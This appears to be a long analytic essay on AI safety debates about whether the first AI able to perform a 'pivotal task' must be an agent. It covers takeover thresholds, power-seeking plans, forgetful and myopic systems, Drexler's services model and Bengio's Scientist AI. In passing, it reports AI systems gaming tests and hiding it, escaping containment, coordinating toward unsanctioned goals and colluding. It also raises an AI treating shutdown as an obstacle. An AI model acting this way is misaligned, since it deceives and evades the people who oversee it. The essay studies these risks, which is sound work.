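Other developers are harder to control. According to *AGI Ruin*, restraint by the leaders only delays the deadline, because weaker and weaker actors will become able to build AGI with a smaller share of the world's computing power. Yudkowsky's estimate that a few leaders would have three months to two years refers to this second way the window can close. A critic of Carlsmith's essay similarly noted that every developer has its own limit to what it can deploy safely, and that survival depends on all of them. A careless company may therefore end a careful company's window early.

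Control of the chip supply could lengthen this period considerably. Shulman pointed out to Yudkowsky that the most advanced chips depend on machines from a single manufacturer, the Dutch company ASML, and that one such machine has over 100,000 parts. Shulman thought that if aliens seized the company, the rest of the world would fail to rebuild the supply chain within two years but would succeed within ten, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable. But existing chips would still work, and Yudkowsky expected that stopping other countries from building a replacement would take military threats against former allies. Shulman's argument also depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large amounts of computing power.

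### What else might come first?

Ngo expected people to first use such systems to create great wealth and many scientific advances, so the world would be taking AGI much more seriously by the time anybody attempted a pivotal task. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, considers more systematically which of AI's large effects on the world will come first, and describes three possible paths.

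On one path, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. People then face extremely advanced agents while their institutions are still much like today's. On a second, AI first drives growth across the economy, and people learn by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability. On the third, AI first becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought thinks of this mostly as background infrastructure, rather than as a tool someone picks up or an agent with a goal.

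Forethought is asking about effects, so it doesn't directly address what kind of system will first be able to do a pivotal task. But earlier effects could change both thresholds. If AI has already made it easier for governments to agree and to detect cheating, a treaty could achieve part of the pivotal task, and the rest would require less research ability. Better information could also make people harder to manipulate, which would raise the takeover threshold. The sudden intelligence explosion would bring neither benefit. Forethought warns that the infrastructure could also do harm, because systems built into people's decisions might mislead them.

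Forethought doubts that the sudden path is the most likely, mainly because technologies rarely advance in large jumps and present systems already seem close to being able to cause major changes. This is a sensible starting assumption, but useful systems also have to spread in time to help. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter edition of the same article, argues in its notes that a technology doesn't always need many users to matter. For example, journalists could consult an automated forecasting system and pass on its results, just as weather forecasts let everyone benefit from satellite data.

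People can also partly choose the order in which technologies arrive. Forethought suggests investing in the technologies that would help most if they came early, and speeding up their adoption. Its 2026 newsletter includes articles on AI tools for strategic awareness and for helping groups reason better. If this works, the first system able to do a pivotal task may have less to do than Yudkowsky assumed. If that system comes about through economic growth, the world would also already have many weaker agents, and people would have some experience controlling them.

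## Why might any system capable of a pivotal task have to be agentic?

People have given four reasons to expect the first system able to perform a pivotal task to be an agent. One is that research ability and takeover ability may come from the same underlying skills. If they do, nobody can build a system that has much of one and little of the other, and there is no safe window of the kind Ngo describes. The other reasons concern the kinds of plan that would work, the difficulty of writing a plan down in advance, and what customers want to buy. Most of these arguments show at best that an agent is likely to come first. The argument about writing plans down comes closest to showing that agency is necessary, but it applies only to tasks full of surprises.

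### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, which he made to Ngo in 2021, is also an argument about training. Engineers might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars. But they can't make it excellent with red cars and incapable with blue ones just by leaving blue cars out of the training, because what it learns about steering and braking doesn't depend on the car's color.

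Yudkowsky believed that research and taking over the world are connected in a similar but less obvious way. Humans prove theorems by reusing abilities that helped their ancestors chip handaxes and deal with one another, so training a machine to prove theorems might also bring it closer to being able to manipulate people. He pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars. He had made this point years earlier to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, later generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued, and with a simpler design.

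Ngo drew a different lesson from GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated worlds before they could reason. Both lessons seem right, because GPT-3 showed that ability spreads easily between subjects and can do so without bringing much persistence in pursuing goals. Yudkowsky himself said that how soon a skill spreads to taking over the world depends on the skill, and he expected this to happen relatively slowly with theorem-proving.

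*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) makes a stricter version of the argument, in which general intelligence is all or nothing. On this view, a generally intelligent system can model any situation and pursue any objective in it, and every use of that ability starts from some objective, so nobody could remove an AI's ability to deceive and plot while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology. The post grants that the general ability might be weak at first, leaving a small range in which the AI couldn't easily take over. The theory is difficult to test on current language models because, the post argues, they know so many ready-made methods that it's very hard to find a problem that would reveal whether they have the general ability.

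A more practical test is to leave one subject out of a model's training and see whether the ability disappears. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter reduced the improvement from 57.5 points to 48, leaving about five sixths of it.

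This looks a lot like the blue car. A hacker has to understand what a program does to find a flaw in it, and so does a programmer who wants to fix it. Hacking would also be useful in a takeover, so here a dangerous skill came along with an ordinary one. But the result has some weaknesses as a test. The remaining data probably included plenty of text about defending software. Both scores are also near the top of the scale, where a few points can represent a large difference, and the model's failures in fact doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

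Filtering worked much better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. After further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing kind of text, they still had substantial gaps in their knowledge. But the models could use the relevant information when the researchers supplied it in the input, as a search engine might.

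The two results probably differ because hacking is largely a skill, while much of the biology is knowledge. A model can learn to find bugs from almost any code, but nobody can work out what a particular microbe does from general principles, because someone has to observe it. The biology models lacked facts like these but could reason about them once they had them.

This makes leaving things out of training a less promising way to make a powerful AI researcher safe. Planning and predicting how people will react are mostly skills rather than facts, and a system that can search the web or run experiments can fill gaps in its knowledge. Filtering might help more with a system that can do neither, since it might never find out how its makers guard their computers.

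Neither experiment tried to remove agency, though. Ngo's best reply to the red-car argument is that an agent needs some specific abilities, such as remembering for weeks what it is doing, and that training need not reward them. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, an earlier language model that, as he remembered it, was trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold increase surprising. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, but he assumed it would happen eventually. If coherence in action extends in the same way, a system trained on one-day tasks might stay coherent for ten days, or even a hundred.

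The strength of the argument depends on how similar research and takeover are. Someone who can drive a red car can also drive a blue one, because only the paint differs. A good cyclist already knows how to judge speed and understand traffic, but still needs lessons to drive a car. The argument therefore makes it likely that a system that is superb at research will be close to having dangerous abilities, but doesn't show that it must have them.

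### Most plans that work gather power

According to Arnold's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, John Wentworth argues that the danger is already present in the search for a plan. On this view, an oracle doesn't avoid the problem by only describing plans and leaving people to carry them out.

In a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, nearly all the plans would be useless, and most of the rest would gather resources in ways that are bad for people. Wentworth's explanation is that "work out what leads to the goal, and do it" takes very little information to specify, while a plan that also respects human values takes far more, because those values are complicated. This is true of the list even before anyone chooses a plan or acts on one.

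Arnold imagined an optimistic researcher who would read the oracle's plans and throw away the unfriendly ones. The researcher might not be able to tell which plans were unfriendly, and might have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Wentworth thought people picture asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Training the oracle to produce only plans that seem reasonable might not help either, because a harmful plan can seem reasonable.

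The best plan may also involve turning the oracle into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the best plan should consider all its user's resources, and that the AI itself is one of the most powerful.

One commenter on Arnold's post doubted that the rarity of good plans matters so much. Picking one good plan out of *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits of information, which is about 7 bits if one plan in a hundred is good and only about 33 if one in ten billion is. The commenter suggested training a neural network to imitate people's judgements of plans and using it to steer the search.

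Another commenter objected that if people need ten hours to judge each plan, they would wait around 100,000 years for the first good one. (This assumes that one plan in a hundred million is good; at one in ten billion, the wait would be about 11 million years.) The first commenter replied that people can compare two bad plans and reward the better one, so they don't have to wait for a perfect plan. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. The commenter guessed that a real plan might need 1,000 to 100,000 bits, but thought that people who could get to 100 bits would probably not hit a fundamental obstacle after that.

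The objector was still partly right, because recognising an answer sometimes helps little in finding it. The hash functions used in cryptography, for example, are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Good plans may also be rare if most plans work by gathering power. People can see whether a robot has done a backflip, but they can judge a plan to cure cancer only by how good it looks.

Another weakness in Wentworth's argument is that training affects which plans a system finds, so they aren't a random sample of all the plans that would work. A model trained on human writing will probably start with the sort of plan that cancer researchers write, which does involve gathering resources, but by applying for grants. The share of workable plans that are dangerous is therefore a poor guide to the first few that such a model would suggest. That share matters more when a task is far beyond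 anything people have done, as a pivotal task probably is, because the model then has fewer human plans to imitate.

Wentworth concludes that a powerful search is dangerous whether or not an agent runs it. If he is right, the choice between agents and oracles matters less, but he hasn't shown that the first system able to do a pivotal task must be an agent.

### Plans too large to write down

Nate Soares, in a comment under Arnold's post, gave a reason why agency might really be necessary. Reality is large and chaotic, so nobody can write down beforehand what to do in every situation that might arise. Chess shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose an oracle has to write out a complete plan for White before the game begins. It can choose a single move for White in each position, but it has to prepare for every reply by Black. If Black has 30 possible replies at each of 40 moves, the number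 of branches is

30⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁹

The oracle would have to write out about 10⁵⁹ branches, or roughly a billion for every atom in the Earth. A program that can respond to Black's moves as they are played has to produce only 40 moves.

Scientific research is harder still. After a surprising experiment, biologists may have to rethink their whole understanding of the subject. To plan for this, an oracle would have to do that rethinking in advance for every possible result. It is much easier to write "do the experiment and think about the result", but carrying out that plan requires something that can think. Soares described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. He concluded that an oracle faced with a hard enough task can return only four things.

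| What the oracle returns | What this means for safety |
|---|---|
| "No plan found" | The oracle is about as useful as a rock |
| "Memory and time exhausted" | The oracle is about as useful as a rock |
| A plan that involves running a reasoner in real time | People have to align that reasoner |
| One step at a time, in response to each new observation | People have to align the oracle, which is now choosing actions as events unfold |

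Soares doubted that the oracle would design a safe reasoner to go with its plan. He argued that if a mind with clear, easily inspected goals were simple to design, people would already be building AI that way. He also thought that an AI able to design such a mind would arrive later than one able to do great damage. Developers would more likely get their first good reasoner from an active system, such as one trained for a long time in many toy environments. Its goals might be impossible to separate from the rest of its mind.

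Of the four arguments, this one makes the best case that agency is necessary. If a task contains enough surprises, something has to respond to them while still aiming at the goal. But not every hard task is like that. Soares thought it plausible, for example, that people could cure cancer with "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error", without a reasoner in the plan, though he knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

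Other commenters looked for ways around the chess example. One suspected that a set of readable instructions might let a beginner beat a particular expert at least once, by exploiting habits that nobody had noticed. Another calculated how well an oracle could do by steering the opponent into forced replies. Even if every move is 98% predictable, a 40-move game goes as planned only about 45% of the time, and real games are much less predictable. The same commenter looked for a forcing opening to use against Magnus Carlsen and found a line that players would follow for its first six moves only about 20% of the time. A perfect chess book might still make a beginner much stronger by teaching concepts that nobody has thought of, but the beginner would be doing the reasoning.

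Soares accepted that chess plans could plausibly be shorter without containing a full reasoner, and said he had oversimplified. His point was that knowing an AI only generates plans isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. People also need to know what kind of thinking compressed the plan and what kind of thinking is needed to carry it out. He encouraged people to look for a pivotal act that needs only shallow reactions to events, though he hadn't found one.

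A good reply to Soares is that the reasoner in the plan could be a human. Engineers building a factory deal with many surprises that the plans don't cover. An oracle could likewise supply the ideas that people lack, while people deal with the surprises. This would work if events moved slowly enough and people could understand what had gone wrong. Some alignment research may meet these conditions. Yudkowsky's nanomachines probably don't, because people who couldn't have designed the machines would struggle to correct them when something unexpected happened.

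It may also be possible to make a fairly safe oracle that gives one step at a time. In a later discussion of Soares's argument, one participant imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a human rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Training on these ratings might produce an AI that tries to please the reviewer rather than one that cares about the outcome six months away. The project would then have a long-term goal that the AI didn't share. The participant thought that companies often work like this. Someone objected that a company succeeds because its employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The participant agreed but said it matters how far in the future their goals lie.

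That seems right, since an AI that cares only about the next rating has little reason to spend months gathering power. But nobody in the discussion knew how much worse such an AI would be at the job. Reviewers may also give poor ratings to work they don't understand, and a pivotal task would probably involve a lot of such work. So the human and the AI together would have to be agentic, but the AI might need to supply only a small part of the agency.

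### Buyers want the work done

Even if people could perform a pivotal task with a tool, companies might build agents first because agents are worth more. The best-known version of this argument is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It is partly a response to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had expected AGI to work much like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action.

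According to Gwern, people don't really want the display. They want to reach their destination without driving, and they would rather have money than excellent advice about which shares to buy. People also slow the work down. If checking by a human takes up a fixed amount of time, then however fast the software becomes,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the human's share of the original time

If a human takes up half the time in each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. As the software gets faster, the human's share of the decision time grows, and so does the reward for removing the human.

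Human checking may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later, the program suggested moves and the human picked one. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made an error, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly help by preparing openings.

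Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An AI learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, which parts of a problem deserve more computation and which experiment to do next. A medical trial that researchers can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would. Gwern adds what the essay calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always act as a tool by doing nothing except answering questions, so

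performance of the best agent ≥ performance of the best tool

The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when it shouldn't act. Even with that assumption, it compares only the best agent with the best tool, so a tool could still be good enough for a particular job before any agent is.

Gwern's idea of agency is also much broader than Ngo's. It includes a neural network selecting which words of a sentence to focus on. A system could make thousands of choices like that without having large goals or pursuing anything after it had answered. The argument that agents learn better may therefore show only that good tools will make many internal decisions. Most of an AI's intelligence might also come from learning to predict huge amounts of fixed data, with relatively little added training in how to act. Gwern partly agrees, and calls reinforcement learning, in which a system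 learns from rewards for its actions, a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

The economic prediction has held up well. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to customers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026).

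Companies are also taking humans out of the loop gradually, much as Gwern expected. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so it has gained independence within a very small range of actions.

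This is good evidence about what companies will build, but weaker evidence about what a pivotal task requires. Someone attempting such a task isn't selling a product and may have strong reasons to accept a slower system. But a slower system could take too long. If human checking doubles the length of a project, a job an agent could do in one year will take two, and Yudkowsky expected the period of safety to last two years at most. The argument therefore makes it likely that any sufficiently capable model will soon run as an agent, whether or not the task needs one.

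### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online resources for Chapter 3 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. They use "want" to mean that the AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

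*Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, from If Anyone Builds It, connects this to the rest of the book. Chapter 3 argues that greater intelligence goes together with taking initiative and pursuing one's own ends. Chapter 4 argues that an AI's preferences will be strange and at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and chapter 5 argues that even small differences would lead it to prefer a world without people.

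Soares had already set out the reasoning behind chapter 3 in a 2023 post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. AI was then poor at long projects and showed little sign of desire, and Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Anyone doing a long project in the real world runs into unexpected obstacles. A system that switches to a new target whenever this happens won't finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its original target. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

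Evolution gives some support to this view. *The Road to Wanting*, from the If Anyone Builds It supplement, compares thermostats with wasps, which can deal with a much wider range of problems, and links wanting to the change from following fixed recipes to learning from experience. The supplement also has an example from AI, in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment during a computer security test to fix a test that wasn't working. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the supplement, stresses that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve generic puzzles rather than to hack. This is good evidence that training on one kind of problem can produce persistence on another, although o1 was still pursuing the goal its testers had set.

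There is some evidence that AIs also pursue goals nobody set. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describes how Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the answers the tests expected and, according to users, sometimes hid what it had done. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this. The supplement attributes the cheating to training that rewards a model for any cheating it gets away with. It also accepts that commercial pressure plays a part in making AIs agentic, since AI companies are deliberately building agents for their customers and investors.

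Soares called his claim almost tautological, and for long projects in a changing world it nearly is, because he defines wanting purely by behaviour. The claim doesn't establish which target the system will pursue. Soares treated that as a separate claim, for which he said he was giving even less argument. He expected the target to differ from the one the developers intended, just as evolution selected humans for having descendants and humans later invented birth control. If he is right, the system will treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle to overcome. But one participant in a discussion of the post, who agreed with Soares about wanting, accepted that an AI that openly wanted whatever its user asked for would be very safe.

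An AI might not keep one goal for long, either. A commenter on Arnold's post observed that people's goals often change during a long project. Someone cleaning a kitchen for five minutes will single-mindedly pursue a clean kitchen, but after months of job hunting, a person may end up wanting a different kind of job. People still accomplish a lot, so a system may not need one fixed goal to be highly capable.

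Another reader accepted Soares's argument for tasks that involve responding to events, but was less sure that it applied to design. An engineer can finish the drawings for a bridge without much interference from the world, while the people who build it have to deal with floods and late deliveries. If the hard part of a pivotal task is producing a design, a system might do that part without the persistence Soares describes. Alignment research involves both kinds of work. A proposal for training a safe AI is a design, but researchers also have to try it on real systems and respond when those systems behave unexpectedly.

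## Why might a much less agentic system get there first?

Every great scientist so far has been human, so people who imagine an AI as good at science as Einstein tend to assume it would also have a human's ambition and persistence. Ngo thinks this may be a mistake, because humans got their drives from evolution, while developers train AIs under quite different conditions.

### What evolution rewarded

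In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed about some of these differences. Human ancestors had to run around surviving all day instead of solving maths problems. Genes also carry little knowledge of the world, so each child has to learn again what its parents already knew. Ngo thought this had made humans better at unfamiliar tasks, and more agentic, than they would otherwise have been, and Yudkowsky called that "indisputable". Developers can simply copy everything a trained model has learned. From there, Ngo's case goes roughly like this:

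1. Evolution selected humans strongly for things like gathering resources, fighting and taking over the tribe, and hardly at all for science.
2. People pursue their goals because of emotions and rewards that evolution built into them. Without these, they would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns.
3. Developers can train a machine directly on intellectual work, so it may overtake humans there while it still lacks the drives and skills that humans use to get their way.
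4. Some level of intelligence may require a kind of reasoning that leads a system to pursue goals in the real world, but that level is probably well above the human one.
5. Systems between those two levels could help to solve alignment before anyone builds one that would decide to take over.

Yudkowsky didn't dispute the first step but objected to the second. He thought humans want to take over the world not only because it resembles things they evolved to do. Ngo agreed. Yudkowsky replied that removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. One remaining reason is that power is useful for almost any goal, even for a machine with no built-in drive to seek it.

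Ngo gave a more hopeful example in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview with Filan. People have bred dogs for a long time, and in some abstract sense a dog could best get what breeders reward by taking over the world. Nobody worries about this, because breeding hasn't pushed dogs' motives in that direction. Ngo hoped the same might be true of AI systems somewhat more intelligent than humans. But dogs couldn't take over the world even if they wanted to, so they are weak evidence about systems that could.

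### Chimpanzees and an imagined species of researchers

One explanation for why humans do science and chimpanzees don't is that human ancestors acquired a new and much more general way of thinking. If so, an AI that acquired it would probably become good at everything at once, including taking over.

Ngo preferred an explanation that doesn't require such a leap. In the document he and Yudkowsky annotated in September 2021, he listed three ways humans differ from chimpanzees. Humans have bigger brains, grow up in a rich culture, and have a range of small adaptations that help them learn from one another, such as infants' attention to language.

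Small adaptations could have had large effects because culture builds up only if people copy it accurately. If each generation keeps half of the techniques it inherits, about one in a thousand survives ten generations, compared with about 90% if each generation keeps 99%. Once culture builds up, evolution also starts to favour people who are good at using it. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so Ngo didn't expect them to make a similar jump later.

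He predicted from this that chimpanzees with the human adaptations for learning and cooperation, raised in an equally rich culture, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He found the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain, partly because people were probably biased towards positive findings.

Ngo then imagined a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that had evolved in an artificial environment where survival depended on intellectual contributions. It would be as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed that it would be superhuman at research, and could make progress in new fields much as a chimpanzee can find its way through an unfamiliar landscape. He admitted that the thought experiment was pretty weird and might not add much. It does show that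 we can infer little about what is possible from human abilities, but it assumes that a species could become brilliant at abstract reasoning without becoming more intelligent in general, which is much of what Yudkowsky disputes.

Ngo's last case, which was closer to real AI, was a system trained only to answer questions, which it does as well as a human. He claimed that getting it to match humans at a range of real-world tasks would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than teaching adults a new abstract subject.

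Beth Barnes raised the most important doubt here, which is that predicting the world and influencing it may have a lot in common. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for her point to rescue it, but her point still weakens Ngo's own chimpanzee analogy. If a system can predict how a customer will respond to any email, someone can use it to find a persuasive one by having it write a hundred and keep the one with the best predicted response. Unlike the chimpanzee, which lacks the knowledge that science requires, the question-answering system already has most of the knowledge it would need to influence the world. It may still lack memory, persistence and any inclination to use that knowledge.

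Yudkowsky raised a different objection, asking which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring machinery that generalises dangerously. Ngo had suggested alignment research, and in 2022 he told Filan that an AI might make progress on mathematical questions related to alignment, or help people give better feedback to other AI systems. He also thought that the presence of many highly capable AIs would alone make governments take the risk more seriously, so "pivotal action" might be the wrong name for the world recognising a problem and handling it. But he couldn't name a specific proposal that he thought would work.

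### A scientist that loses the thread

Ngo had in mind an AI scientist that does good experiments for a few days but forgets what it is doing within weeks, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. He thought it might lack self-awareness for the same reason.

A much less agentic system might make discoveries, but it would be bad at a long campaign for power. Ngo thought that running a company, for example, takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to think about one's own thinking, while mathematics depends much more on recognising patterns.

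Yudkowsky counted limiting a system's memory among the obvious ways to make a pivotal task less dangerous, though he didn't think all such measures together would make it safe. He said developers should raise the limit slowly, and no further than the task requires. But he asked what anyone could do with an intelligence weakened in this way, since a rock is also very safe but can't save the world.

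People could try to use a forgetful AI scientist for a long project by having it write notes at the end of each day and giving them to a fresh copy the next morning. This could work well for research, but the notes would restore some of the missing coherence, making the whole system more agentic than the model alone. It would still have an advantage over a system with its own long memory, because a plan that took months would have to pass through the notes, where people could read it unless the system learned to hide things there.

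By 2022 Ngo expected the limit to be temporary. He told Filan that AI would beat humans at many tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or perhaps a day before it could do "strategically vital" tasks that take six months or a year. He also thought each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the last. Going from a day to six months takes between seven and eight doublings. If task length doubled every four months, AI would close that gap in about two and a half years.

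Ngo's examples of strategically vital tasks included starting companies and long-term research, which creates a problem for his argument. If solving alignment takes research of that kind, a lack of coherence will delay the pivotal task just as it delays a takeover. His argument therefore requires that alignment research, unlike a takeover, can be split into short pieces that people can put together. Checking proofs and running experiments may well split up this way, but it is much less obvious that finding the right way to think about the problem does.

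### Three ways of training an AI

What an AI lacks depends on what its training rewards, and Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI.

| Kind of training | What it rewards | What Ngo expected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | Predicting parts of existing text, code or video | A gradually improving model of the world |
| Task-based reinforcement learning | Doing well on bounded tasks, probably as judged by people | Large changes in the world before the third kind matters |
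| Open-ended reinforcement learning | Achieving long-term goals in rich environments | Most of the probability of catastrophe |

Ngo saw no sharp line between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a more abstract level, and if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. Yudkowsky agreed, but said this didn't show that systems like GPT-3 could keep going deeper until they matched humans, since earlier designs had got stuck. He refused to say which abilities were missing, because he didn't think anybody who knew should publish a list.

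Yudkowsky and Ngo also partly agreed about the second kind of training. Yudkowsky accepted a version of the claim that bounded tasks are safer, but he thought the safety came from the limits on the tasks, with little or none from the human feedback. Ngo also hoped that "iterated amplification", a proposal for using AI helpers to supervise work too hard for people to judge alone, would make this kind of training more powerful. He conceded that it didn't directly address the hardest case, aligning agents from open-ended training.

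Ngo thought disaster from open-ended training was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals is very slow and he expected sufficiently rich artificial environments to be hard to create. Yudkowsky didn't think creating environments would delay anyone for long, because making a problem harder usually takes less effort than solving it, just as a puzzle is easier to scramble than to solve.

Slow feedback is a better reason, but it applies to some tasks more than others. A developer who trains an AI on real six-month projects can complete only two rounds a year. But if all the work happens on a computer, a project that takes a person six months, or about 1,000 working hours, takes roughly four days at ten times human speed. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for a start-up's customers or a politician's next election. This difference supports Ngo's expectation that AI will learn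 research before it learns to gain power, at least for research that needs no laboratory. It also means that long software projects are among the first long tasks developers can train AI on.

### Has training moved away from what Ngo relied on?

To a large extent, training now rewards the skills that Ngo hoped it would have no reason to reward. Since 2024, AI companies have made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, use tools and carry out long tasks, especially in programming, where a program can check the result. Each task is still bounded, because it has a definite end, but to finish it the model has to keep track of its progress, detect errors and find a way around them. The length of task that models can complete has grown quickly. Ngo's forgetful scientist was a reasonable forecast in 2021, but companies have since worked hard to improve models'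 memory.

It's still true that few tasks reward a model for wanting anything after the task is over, but Ngo doubted how much protection this gives. Some researchers hoped to build "myopic" systems, which care only about the near future, but in the 2022 interview Ngo said that a highly competent system must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods. He hadn't seen how to apply that pressure without making the system pursue long-term goals. He also credited Yudkowsky with the point that intelligence involves abstracting from particular cases. Developers want an AI to do that with everything except the small goals they give it, and this exception becomes less natural as the AI becomes more intelligent.

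This is close to Yudkowsky's view, and Ngo said the two of them agreed more than readers of their debate might expect. They still disagreed about when the argument starts to apply. Ngo accepted it for extremely intelligent systems but not necessarily for ones noticeably better than humans at research. He compared reasoning from perfect rationality to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light.

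Recent events suggest that the trouble starts earlier than Ngo hoped. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes a series of serious incidents from the previous few months. Agents escaped from containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The unspecified goals are worse for Ngo's case than the cheating, because an agent that cheats is still pursuing its task. He expected most of the danger to come from open-ended training, which he thought was far away.

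So Ngo's argument no longer works well as a forecast of what companies will build if left to themselves. It could still be good advice, since nothing forces developers to reward persistence. Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed what developers might build instead.

### Drexler's economy of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded job with limited time and resources. One example, from Slate Star Codex's review of the book, is a superhuman translation app. No single service has to be general, because some specialise in developing AI and can produce a new service whenever somebody needs one. AI can therefore speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

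Under this model, people would carry out a pivotal task by requesting many pieces of work from separate AI services. One service might propose designs, another might check them for faults, and a third might estimate the side effects. The people running the project would set the goal and decide what to do next.

There were economic arguments for and against this picture. A commenter on the 2021 document thought that narrow systems could usually do a job with about a hundredth of the computing power, so people would rather have a hundred of them than one AGI. Ngo told Filan there was reason to expect the opposite, because training works very well when developers adjust one whole system at once, so that all its parts learn to work together. Events so far mostly fit Ngo's argument. Companies do sell AI as services, but a few general models provide many of them.

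*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that even narrow AIs could collude. Drexler had argued that designers could prevent this by training the systems differently and limiting how they communicate. That defence is much weaker if one copy of a model proposes a plan and another copy checks it.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a single highly intelligent system that has no goals. In his 2025 design for a "Scientist AI", a world model generates theories to explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

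The world model gives each theory a weight, following Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the observations if the theory is true

Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, so a complicated theory has to fit the observations much better than a simple one to compete with it. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight × probability of the answer under that theory)

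Suppose two theories about a new drug remain. The second is two bits longer, which divides its weight by four, but it makes the observations four times as likely. These effects cancel, and the weights add up to 1, so each theory has a weight of 1/2. If the risk of serious harm is 1% under the first theory and 31% under the second, the system should report 16%. A system that had settled on the simpler first theory would report 1%, which might lead somebody to approve the drug.

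Nobody can list every theory, so both parts have to use neural networks as approximations. Bengio and his colleagues propose generative flow networks, which learn to produce theories in proportion to their weights instead of searching for the single best one. Such a network can still miss good theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares finding them all to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

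*Superintelligent Agents* separates the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. A good world model could therefore generate practice examples for the inference machine, which would then need less real data. The paper concedes that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories about particular domains, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

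A model that imitates human text may pick up human goals from it. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this through what its designers call contextualisation. If a web page claims that a bridge is safe, the training data records that somebody made the claim. Whether the bridge is safe is treated as a separate, unobserved fact, which the system has to estimate as one possible cause of the claim, alongside others such as the writer's wish to sell the bridge. When users later ask whether the bridge is safe, they are asking about that fact, not what a person would say.

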